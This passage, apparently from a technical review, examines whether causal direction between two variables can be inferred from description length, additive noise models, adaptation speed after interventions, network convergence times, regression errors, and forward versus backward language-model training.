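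Replacing K in the Markov condition does not help identify the causal direction. The ordinary statistical version uses entropy, and Liang, Buchholz and Schölkopf (2025), in *Algorithmic causal structure emerging through compression*, cite work from 2010 on a wider family, the submodular information measures, for which a new item adds no more information to a collection than to any part of it. But every Markov condition concerns which variables become irrelevant once others are known, so it rules out neither direction when there are only two dependent variables. The direction has to come from the postulate about mechanisms.

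### An example with eight values

Let X take the values 0 to 7 with arbitrary probabilities, and let Y = X + N, where N is 0 or 1 and does not depend on X. In the causal order, we need seven numbers to describe P(X), since the eight probabilities add up to 1, and one number to describe P(Y|X), the probability q that N is 1. At 10 bits per number, the total is 80 bits.

In the reverse order, Y has nine possible values, so P(Y) takes eight numbers. X must be 0 when Y is 0 and 7 when Y is 8. For each of the seven values in between, X is either Y or Y − 1, so P(X|Y) takes seven more numbers. The total is 150 bits.

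These 15 numbers cannot vary freely. If p_x is the probability that X = x, then for y from 1 to 7

P(X = y | Y = y) = p_y(1 − q) / (p_y(1 − q) + p_{y−1}q).

Someone who has the seven numbers in P(X|Y) needs only q to compute P(Y). The two parts therefore share about 70 bits, and separate descriptions include those bits twice.

Janzing and Schölkopf give a general version of this argument. If there are A possible choices for P(X) and B for P(Y|X), then there can be A × B different versions of P(Y), and as many of P(X|Y). The description in the reverse order can be twice as long as the one in the causal order, but no longer, apart from a constant, because a program can compute each of P(Y) and P(X|Y) from the joint distribution.

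The doubling occurs only because the postulate requires separate descriptions. A coder who may use P(X|Y) when describing P(Y) needs about 80 bits in either order. The causal factorization is special because its parts, even when described separately, are together as short as the best description of the joint distribution.

### Stochastic complexity

Budhathoki and Vreeken (2017), in *Causal Inference by Stochastic Complexity*, replaced K with a quantity that a computer can calculate quickly. Stochastic complexity measures data relative to a whole class of models:

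S(data) = −log₂ P(data | best-fitting model) + log₂ R.

R is the sum, over every possible data set of the same size, of the probability that each data set gets from its own best-fitting model. R is large if the class can fit almost anything, so log₂ R penalizes flexibility. No other code has a smaller worst-case overhead compared with the best model in the class, even if the process that generated the data lies outside the class.

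For variables with finitely many values, Budhathoki and Vreeken used the class of all probability tables. They compared S(X) + S(Y|X) with S(Y) + S(X|Y) and took the order with the smaller total as the causal one. On 95 of the Tübingen pairs, a standard collection of real data sets with known causes and effects, the method was right about 67% of the time. Random guessing would usually be right on between 40% and 60% of them. When the pairs were ranked by the gap between the two totals, the method was right on all of the top 21 and on 80% of the top 45%.

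With full tables, both orders reproduce the same observed frequencies, so they fit the data equally well and only the penalties differ. If the code for Y always allows all of Y's values, and likewise for X, the penalties depend only on how often each x and each y occurs. Shuffling the y-values among the observations would then destroy any relation between the variables but leave the inferred direction unchanged, a consequence of the formulas that Budhathoki and Vreeken do not discuss.

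In the eight-value example, suppose that X is spread evenly, N is a fair coin, and 1,600 observations match the expected counts exactly. The penalties then come to 229.8 bits in the causal order and 229.4 in the reverse order, so the method narrowly picks the wrong direction. It misses the 70-bit advantage because its class cannot express the fact that the same coin acts on every x. How many numbers each order takes depends on what the code can express:

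| What the code can express | Causal order | Reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Any probability table | 7 + 64 = 71 | 8 + 63 = 71 |
| Which pairs of values are possible | 7 + 8 = 15 | 8 + 7 = 15 |
| That N is the same coin for every x | 7 + 1 = 8 | 8 + 7 = 15 |

The separate distributions of X and Y can still hold a clue to the direction. Janzing and Schölkopf describe a case in which X has several sharp peaks and Y has the same peaks, but blurred. A simple random process turns the sharp peaks into the blurred ones, but the description of a random process in the other direction has to include the positions of the peaks. Janzing and Schölkopf proved that, averaged over the possible positions, this description takes at least as many bits as the entropy added by the blurring. Such clues may explain why Budhathoki and Vreeken's method does better than chance.

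### From distributions to data

The postulate is about true distributions, but researchers have only samples. Practical methods therefore use two-part codes, which count the bits needed to describe the data as well as the distribution. Janzing and Schölkopf suggested such a rule in 2008 but could not see how to derive it from their Markov condition.

In *Formally Justifying MDL-based Inference of Cause and Effect*, Marx and Vreeken (2021) used K to measure the length of a two-part code. The code describes both mechanisms, then the observed x-values given P(X) and the observed y-values given the x-values and P(Y|X). They proved that, on average, its total length equals K(P(X)) + K(P(Y|X)) plus the entropy of the joint distribution, up to a constant. The entropy is the same for both factorizations, so including the data doesn't change the difference in length between them, which stays at 70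 bits in the eight-value example.

The theorem requires finitely many values and rational probabilities, and its code must describe the true distributions. To read the shorter order as the causal one, Marx and Vreeken also assume that the postulate holds and that there are no hidden common causes. Their total still contains K, so the result supports the general form of two-part scores but does not show that any particular model class is good. The paper has no test pairs.

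They also warn against using the data a mechanism acts on to describe the mechanism. In the causal order, this doesn't shorten the description, because the x-values contain no information about P(Y|X). In the reverse order, the y-values can shorten the description of P(X|Y), and the difference in length between the two orders may disappear.

Estimating the mechanisms from a sample causes a similar problem. Janzing and Steudel (2009) point out in *Justifying additive-noise-model based causal discovery via algorithmic information theory* that the observed frequency of a y-value given x is always a fraction whose denominator is the number of times x occurred. The estimate of P(Y|X) therefore contains information about P(X) even when the true mechanisms are independent. Their remedy is to estimate P(Y|X) from a subsample in which every x occurs equally often.

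Liang and colleagues dispute the link between two-part codes and the postulate. In their counterexample, X is Gaussian with variance σ², and Y equals X plus Gaussian noise of the same variance. The two mechanisms share σ, so the true direction violates the postulate, but a two-part code can still select it. Both papers can be right, because Marx and Vreeken's theorem is about which order has the smaller total, while the postulate has the stricter requirement that the total equal K of the joint distribution. Neither order meets that requirement here.

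### Additive noise models

An additive noise model assumes that Y = f(X) + E, where the noise E is independent of X. For most choices of f and of the distributions, no such model exists in the reverse direction. Researchers have used this to infer that X causes Y whenever an additive noise model fits only from X to Y. But a different kind of mechanism, running from Y to X, could produce the same data.

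Janzing and Steudel showed that this would take a remarkable coincidence. In one version of their result, X and Y take the values 0 to m − 1, where m is a prime number, and sums wrap around from m − 1 to 0. Suppose an additive noise model holds exactly from X to Y, every pair of values has some probability, and f is not constant. Then P(X|Y), together with two whole numbers below m, determines P(Y). The parts of the reverse factorization therefore share at least

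K(P(Y)) − 2 log₂ m

bits, up to a constant. With m = 11 and ten probabilities of 10 bits each, they share at least 93 of the 100 bits in P(Y). If Y were the cause, its distribution would have to be tuned to the mechanism almost completely, which the postulate forbids.

The argument fails when P(Y) is simple. If X and the noise are both Gaussian and f is linear, an additive noise model exists in both directions. Describing P(Y) then takes only two numbers, its mean and variance, and knowing P(X|Y) does not shorten that description.

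Real data fit an additive noise model only approximately, and the version of the theorem for this case requires the mutual information between X and the noise, a measure of how much they depend on each other, to be extremely small. For m = 11 and a tolerance of 0.01 in the description of P(Y), it can be at most about 10⁻¹⁸. Janzing and Steudel note that estimates of mutual information from n observations are accurate to about 1/n, so checking this condition would take about 10¹⁸ observations. The paper explains why additive noise is evidence of causal direction, but it cannot certify the direction inferred from a real data set, and it reports no tests on pairs.

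### Mechanisms that repeat

The postulate also has trouble when one mechanism acts many times. Janzing and Schölkopf consider a time series in which the same rule produces each value from the one before, and whose distribution stays constant. The mechanisms at different times are identical, so they are as far from independent as possible. The forward rule also determines the backward rule, so the backward rule can be at most a constant longer. Similarly, one rule governs every step of the Game of Life, so describing each step separately would repeat that rule.

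Liang and colleagues let a program store a mechanism once and copy it. Their programs compute probabilities by multiplying mechanisms together and can express every distribution at a given numerical precision. Restricting programs to this form gives a computable upper bound on K. Liang and colleagues say that X "algorithmically causes" Y if the program with the shortest total description contains a rule that gives Y from X and none that gives X from Y.

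They proved that a factorization can be far shorter than a single table covering all variables and environments when the programs store mechanisms as probability tables. Take three variables with 16 values each, observed in ten environments, such as ten countries. The full table has 40,960 entries. If the first variable depends on only one of the others, and only that mechanism differs between environments, the factorized tables have 2,816. But the saving comes from leaving out an irrelevant variable, so it can't be used to tell which of two dependent variables is the cause.

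A second result covers reuse across environments. Suppose a program must assign one of 18 mechanisms to each of ten environments. Choosing separately for each environment takes about 42 bits. If the environments use only two mechanisms, naming those two and then specifying which one each environment uses takes about 18 bits.

Reuse of parameter values across environments can reveal the causal direction when data from a single environment cannot. In one of their experiments, X was Gaussian, Y was a multiple of X plus Gaussian noise, and the parameters varied across five environments. Within each environment, the two directions fit equally well. Across all five, the causal direction needs eight distinct parameter values, because many values recur. Counted the same way, the reverse direction needs 11. With only ten observations per environment, the shortest description used fewer values than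 the true process did, because the extra values would have improved the fit too little to offset the length they added.

Liang and colleagues tested their method only on synthetic data, and they do not claim that it recovers the true causes. "Algorithmic causality" is a property of the program that a particular code selects. They consider the true graph ill-defined in their setting, where it is unknown which variables an intervention changed.

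### Comparing two upper bounds

Each computable code gives an upper bound on K, and comparing two upper bounds may not show which true value is smaller. In the eight-value example, the true lengths are about 80 and 150 bits. A code that uses 100 more bits than necessary on the first description and 10 more on the second gives 180 and 160, which reverses the order. More data may not fix this, because the extra bits may come from something the code has no short way to express.

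A reasonable-looking class can cause such a reversal. The volume of a round drop of water determines its width, which is proportional to the cube root of the volume. A code that allows only polynomials can describe the volume as a function of the width with a single term, a constant times the width cubed. Describing the width as a function of the volume takes many terms and still fits imperfectly, so the wrong direction gets the shorter description. Adding a cube root to the code's grammar makes the two formulas about equally long.

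Algorithmic independence is also harder to test than statistical independence. A strong enough correlation in a large sample is good evidence that two variables depend on each other. But finding a short program that computes string x from string y doesn't show that the strings are dependent. As Janzing and Schölkopf note, x may also have an undiscovered short program of its own, in which case the two strings share almost no information. A search for short programs therefore can't establish either dependence or independence.

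One reply is to restrict the claim to the model class. The method of Budhathoki and Vreeken then shows which order is shorter relative to probability tables, and its worst-case guarantee applies to exactly that comparison. This narrower claim is sound, but it isn't about K, and researchers still need test pairs to check whether the shorter order is the causal one. Choosing the class before seeing the data and using it in both directions prevents a researcher from picking the answer, but it doesn't remove a bias like the one in the drop example. Refusing to decide when the gap is small helps, as the results on the Tübingen pairs suggest, but a biased class can produce large gaps too.

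Janzing and Steudel prove a lower bound on the information that the reverse mechanisms share, so they don't have to compare upper bounds. The bound contains K(P(Y)), which is uncomputable, but the counting argument shows that it is large for nearly all distributions in a big family. This is the most rigorous way to recover the original postulate, although it covers only one kind of mechanism.

Liang and colleagues accept that the choice of code is subjective. They describe a code that lists the full probability table for every distribution, which gives all distributions the same length and so favors none. They conjecture that a good code would rank distributions in the same order as some universal computer does, but have no proof that their own codes do so. With unlimited data, the length of the program becomes negligible, and their method can no longer choose between programs that compute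 the same distribution. When randomized experiments on the variables are possible, they consider the standard methods of causal inference more convincing than their own.

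## Is the causal direction easier for gradient descent to learn?

Even if the causal factorization has the shorter description, gradient descent may not learn it faster. Researchers have tested this by measuring how quickly a trained model recovers when one mechanism changes, and by comparing how long networks take to learn to predict effect from cause and cause from effect on the same data.

### Recovering from a change

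*A Meta-Transfer Objective for Learning to Disentangle Causal Mechanisms* (Bengio, Deleu and colleagues, 2019) proposed that causal models adapt faster when the data distribution changes. Suppose rain (A) causes people to open umbrellas (B). If the climate becomes wetter, P(A) changes but P(B|A) does not, so a model factorized as P(A)P(B|A) only has to relearn P(A). A model factorized as P(B)P(A|B) has to relearn both parts.

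If A and B each take N values, P(A) has N − 1 free parameters and P(B|A) has N(N − 1), so the causal model has N² − 1 in total. The reverse model, P(B)P(A|B), has the same number. After a change in P(A) alone, the causal model has to re-estimate only the N − 1 parameters of P(A), while the reverse model has to re-estimate all N² − 1. With N = 10, those counts are 9 and 99. If training had already set the causal model's other 90 parameters correctly, their average gradient on the new data is zero.

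Bengio and colleagues simulated 10,000 such changes with N = 10. The causal model recovered faster, and the difference was largest in the first 10 to 20 examples. Both models eventually fitted the new data equally well. The researchers used this difference in speed to find the causal direction, with a method that shifts belief towards whichever model predicts better while it adapts. Belief in the correct direction approached certainty within 500 changes.

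All these changes affected the cause. Le Priol, Babanezhad Harikandeh and colleagues (2020), in *An Analysis of the Adaptation Speed of Causal Models*, also studied interventions on the effect. They pointed out that counting parameters is not enough, because the usual guarantees for SGD depend on how far the parameters have to move. After T steps, the expected excess loss is at most

(‖θ₀ − θ*‖²/c + cB²) / (2√T),

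where θ₀ is the starting point, θ* is the nearest optimum, c sets the step size and B limits the size of the gradients. The main difference between the two models is the squared distance ‖θ₀ − θ*‖².

For variables with K values, Le Priol and colleagues proved that a change to the cause makes this squared distance at least K times as large for the reverse model as for the causal model. But an intervention on the effect can favour the reverse model. Suppose someone opens umbrellas at random, whatever the weather. The causal model stores a separate distribution of B for each value of A, so it has to learn the new distribution K times. The reverse model has to learn the new P(B) only once, and make P(A|B) the same for every B. If the new distribution is far enough from the old one, the distance is smaller for the reverse model.

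In simulations with K = 20 and original mechanisms drawn uniformly at random, the reverse model recovered faster than the causal model after changes to the effect. Its lead was smaller than the causal model's lead after changes to the cause, so the causal model was still ahead on average over equal numbers of each change. With sparser mechanisms, the causal model had a slight advantage after changes to the cause, and neither model had an advantage after changes to the effect.

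The intervention on B adds little description length because a short program can specify the new distribution once, with no dependence on A, but gradient descent on a table has to change each of the K rows.

Later work found modest advantages for causal models. In *On the Generalization and Adaption Performance of Causal Models* (2022), they adapted slightly faster than other modular models and mostly updated the modules that the intervention had changed. *Adaptation Speed Analysis for Fairness-aware Causal Models* (2023) added a sensitive attribute, such as sex, and found that causal and anticausal models adapted equally fast when only the distribution of that attribute changed.

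Bengio and colleagues also found that the causal model fitted the data faster even before any change. This may be a result of how they simulated the data. Le Priol and colleagues showed that drawing the mechanisms uniformly tends to make the effect's distribution flatter than the cause's. Their alternative way of drawing mechanisms, which produces sparser ones, treats the two variables symmetrically, so neither direction can be learned faster from scratch on average.

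### Timing two networks

Tamim (2026), in *Causal Direction from Convergence Time*, proposed a more direct test. One network learns to predict Y from X and another learns to predict X from Y. The direction whose error on held-out data first falls below a fixed threshold (0.05 in the main experiments) counts as causal. Both variables must first be rescaled to mean 0 and variance 1. The theory assumes an additive noise model, Y = f(X) + ε, in which f is nonlinear and injective, meaning it never gives two different inputs the same output.

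The argument has three lemmas. According to the first, the forward network's errors approach the noise ε, which is independent of X, while an imperfect reverse network's errors stay correlated with Y. According to the second, the reverse direction has a higher minimum error, and the size of this unavoidable error varies with Y, which makes the gradients noisier in a way that depends on the input. According to the third, if the gradient cannot become small while the loss is still far above its minimum, then training takes more steps to reach the threshold when the minimum is higher or the gradients have this kind of noise.

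The first lemma compares a partly trained reverse network with a fully trained forward one. A partly trained forward network's errors are generally correlated with X too, and a perfect reverse network's errors are uncorrelated with Y. The second lemma gives the minimum error in each direction but does not prove that the reverse direction's is higher.

Tamim tested six combinations of network and optimizer, each with five random starts. The method was right in all 30 runs for a sine function and all 30 for an exponential. For Y = X³ + ε, it was right in 26 of 30 runs with rescaling and 6 of 30 without. Without rescaling, X³ has variance 15 when X has variance 1, so the forward network must reduce a much larger error to get below the same threshold.

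Besides unscaled data, Tamim lists two cases where the method should fail. If f is linear and everything is Gaussian, the two directions are equally hard. The method scored 0 of 30 in this case because the networks took almost exactly the same number of steps. The other case is a function that is not injective, such as X². If X is symmetric around zero, the best prediction of X from Y is always zero, which a network can learn almost immediately.

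### Error floors

A fixed threshold mixes how fast a network learns with how low its error can go. Even a perfect network has some error left. After rescaling, these error floors are

forward: Var(ε) / Var(Y)

reverse: average of Var(X|Y) / Var(X).

In the linear Gaussian case, the forward and backward floors both equal 1 − ρ², where ρ is the correlation between X and Y. For example, if Y = 2X + ε and X and ε each have variance 1, then Var(Y) = 5 and the forward floor is 1/5. The variance of X given Y is 1 − 4/5, so the backward floor is also 1/5.

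Here are the floors for five mechanisms when the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1. X is standard normal in the first four.

| Mechanism | Forward floor | Reverse floor |
|---|---|---|
| 2X | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |
| X³ | 0.0007 | about 0.04 |
| Cube root of X | 0.012 | about 0.06 |
| X² | 0.005 | 1 |
| Two groups, each moved towards zero | 0.009 | 0.0016 |

For X³, the reverse floor is only just below Tamim's threshold of 0.05. In one of Tamim's runs, the forward network crossed the threshold at step 161, while the reverse network levelled off just above it and ran to the 3,000-step limit. This 19-fold gap in steps is mostly due to where Tamim set the threshold and the limit.

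In the cube root example, the forward direction has the lower error floor even though its function is less simple. The forward function is infinitely steep at zero, while the best reverse prediction is close to a smooth cubic, which spectral bias should make easier to learn. But only the forward network can reach an error below 0.05.

In the last row, X is spread evenly over two groups, from −3 to −2 and from 2 to 3, and the mechanism moves each group towards zero by 1.5. The inverse moves each group away from zero by 1.5, so the two functions are equally simple. The reverse floor is lower because X is more spread out than Y. Only the reverse network could reach a threshold of 0.005, so the method would choose the wrong direction. A few data points between the groups would barely change this.

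The results for X² also fit the error floor better than they fit Tamim's theory. A network that always predicts zero has an error of 1, so it never reaches 0.05. The method was right in all 30 runs of the main test, which Tamim dismisses as success for the wrong reasons. In a second experiment, the reverse network supposedly converged within 25 steps and the method was wrong all ten times. That experiment probably used a different stopping rule, since a network that predicts zero could not have met this one.

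Testing the method with a standard normal X makes it look more reliable than it is. For an increasing f and small noise variance σ², the forward floor is about σ²/Var(f(X)), and the reverse floor is about σ² times the average of 1/f′(X)². When X is standard normal, Var(f(X)) is at least the square of the average slope, and the average of 1/f′(X)² is at least 1 divided by that square. The forward floor is therefore never higher than the reverse floor, so such tests cannot reveal cases like the two groups.

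A fairer test would count the steps each network needs to remove, say, 90% of its reducible error. The Rule 30 experiment by Finzi and colleagues comes closer because it compared each direction with its own theoretical limit.

Tamim also reports 96% accuracy on 108 of the Tübingen cause-effect pairs, against 63% for a standard additive-noise method. To get its error below the 0.05 threshold, a network must explain more than 95% of the variation in the output, which is rarely possible with noisy real data. If neither network reaches the threshold, both train until the limit and tie. Most pairs did score near zero, so it is hard to see how the method could identify 96% of the directions. The result needs replication before it can be treated as strong evidence.

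### Comparing the errors directly

*Analysis of cause-effect inference by comparing regression errors* (Blöbaum, Janzing and colleagues, 2018) describes an earlier method that uses regression error instead of training time. The method fits a regression in each direction and takes the direction with the smaller error as causal.

They proved that this works for an increasing function as the noise approaches zero, if both variables are rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The data then form a thick line. Its vertical width is the error in predicting the effect, and its horizontal width is the error in predicting the cause. The horizontal width equals the vertical width divided by the slope. If the slope is uncorrelated with where the data and noise are concentrated, the error in predicting the cause is at least as large on average, and the two errors are equal only when the function is a straight line.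 This condition is a version of the independence postulate. The two-group example violates it because the function is steepest exactly where the data are.

Comparing the errors directly fails on linear data, as Tamim's method does. Blöbaum and colleagues expected non-injective functions to widen the gap in errors because they lose information about the cause, and their experiments supported this. Error floors can therefore explain most of Tamim's pattern without any difference in learning speed.

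On 100 Tübingen pairs, comparing regression errors did about as well as a method based on description length, and better than five others. The best regression model was ax² + c, which is too simple to fit most of the true relationships. Blöbaum and colleagues speculate that a simple model loses less accuracy in the causal direction because the function there tends to be simpler. If so, simplicity as well as noise would contribute to the method's success, but they leave this open.

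### Text forwards and backwards

A language model can learn to predict either the next word or the previous one. Multiplying the conditional probabilities in either order gives the probability of the whole text, so a perfect model would have the same total loss in both directions. *Reversal Invariance in Autoregressive Language Models* (Sahasrabudhe, 2025) concludes from this symmetry that standard training does not distinguish between the two directions.

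Real training is slightly sensitive to direction. In *Arrows of Time for Large Language Models*, Papadopoulos, Wenger and Hongler (2024) trained identical models on the same text forwards and backwards. For models with 405 million weights, the backward loss was higher than the forward loss by 0.76% for English and 2.65% for French. The forward loss was lower in all eleven languages they tested. The gap grew with the length of text the model could see and generally with model size, and the smallest English model did slightly better backwards. Reversing the text before dividing it into tokens gave the same result, so tokenization did not cause the gap.

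The size of the gap is a weak indicator of what a model can do. In *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024), GPT-2 models trained on reversed neuroscience papers predicted text worse than forward models at all three sizes, but did about as well on BrainBench, a neuroscience benchmark.

Papadopoulos and colleagues built artificial languages to show how such a gap can arise. In one, each text consists of two prime numbers below 100,000 followed by their product. A perfect model would have a loss of 17.6 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits) in either direction. The forward model reached 22.2 and the backward model about 30, because multiplying is easier than factoring.

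Their other explanation relies on parity. Suppose a mechanism turns 20 bits x₁ to x₂₀ into y₁ = x₁ and y_k = x_{k−1} + x_k (mod 2) for k > 1. Each y depends on at most two bits, but recovering x₂₀ directly from the y's requires the parity of all 20. Short programs can compute both directions exactly, yet the forward one should be much easier to learn by gradient descent. Papadopoulos and colleagues note that the inverse of a sparse rule is usually less sparse. In their experiments, forward models also adapted faster when a few entries in a sparse rule changed.

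This supports an advantage in the causal direction better than convergence times do, but it depends on the mechanism. If each y_k were instead the parity of the first k bits, the causal direction would be the hard one, while in the inverse direction each input bit could be recovered from at most two output bits.

The gap for natural text is weak evidence about causal direction, because word order need not follow causal order. "The window broke because a ball hit it" puts the effect first. Papadopoulos and colleagues suggest that languages may have evolved to be easy to learn forwards, which would produce a gap whatever the text described. *Stochastic Thermodynamics for Autoregressive Generative Models* (2026) notes that a forward model gives the reversed sentence "book a is This" an extremely low probability because of its grammar, and proposes reversing the order of larger blocks while keeping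 the words within each block in order. Training models on blocks in both orders would better test whether they learn descriptions of events more easily from cause to effect.

Some language data sets have a known causal direction. In translation data, for example, the translator produces the translation from the original. *Causal Direction of Data Collection Matters* (2021) compared description lengths in the two directions on data of this kind. *Causality for Natural Language Processing* (2025) summarizes the finding as a "causal footprint" that the collection process typically leaves in the data. This comparison is more relevant to causal direction than reversed text is, but it measures compression rather than learning speed.
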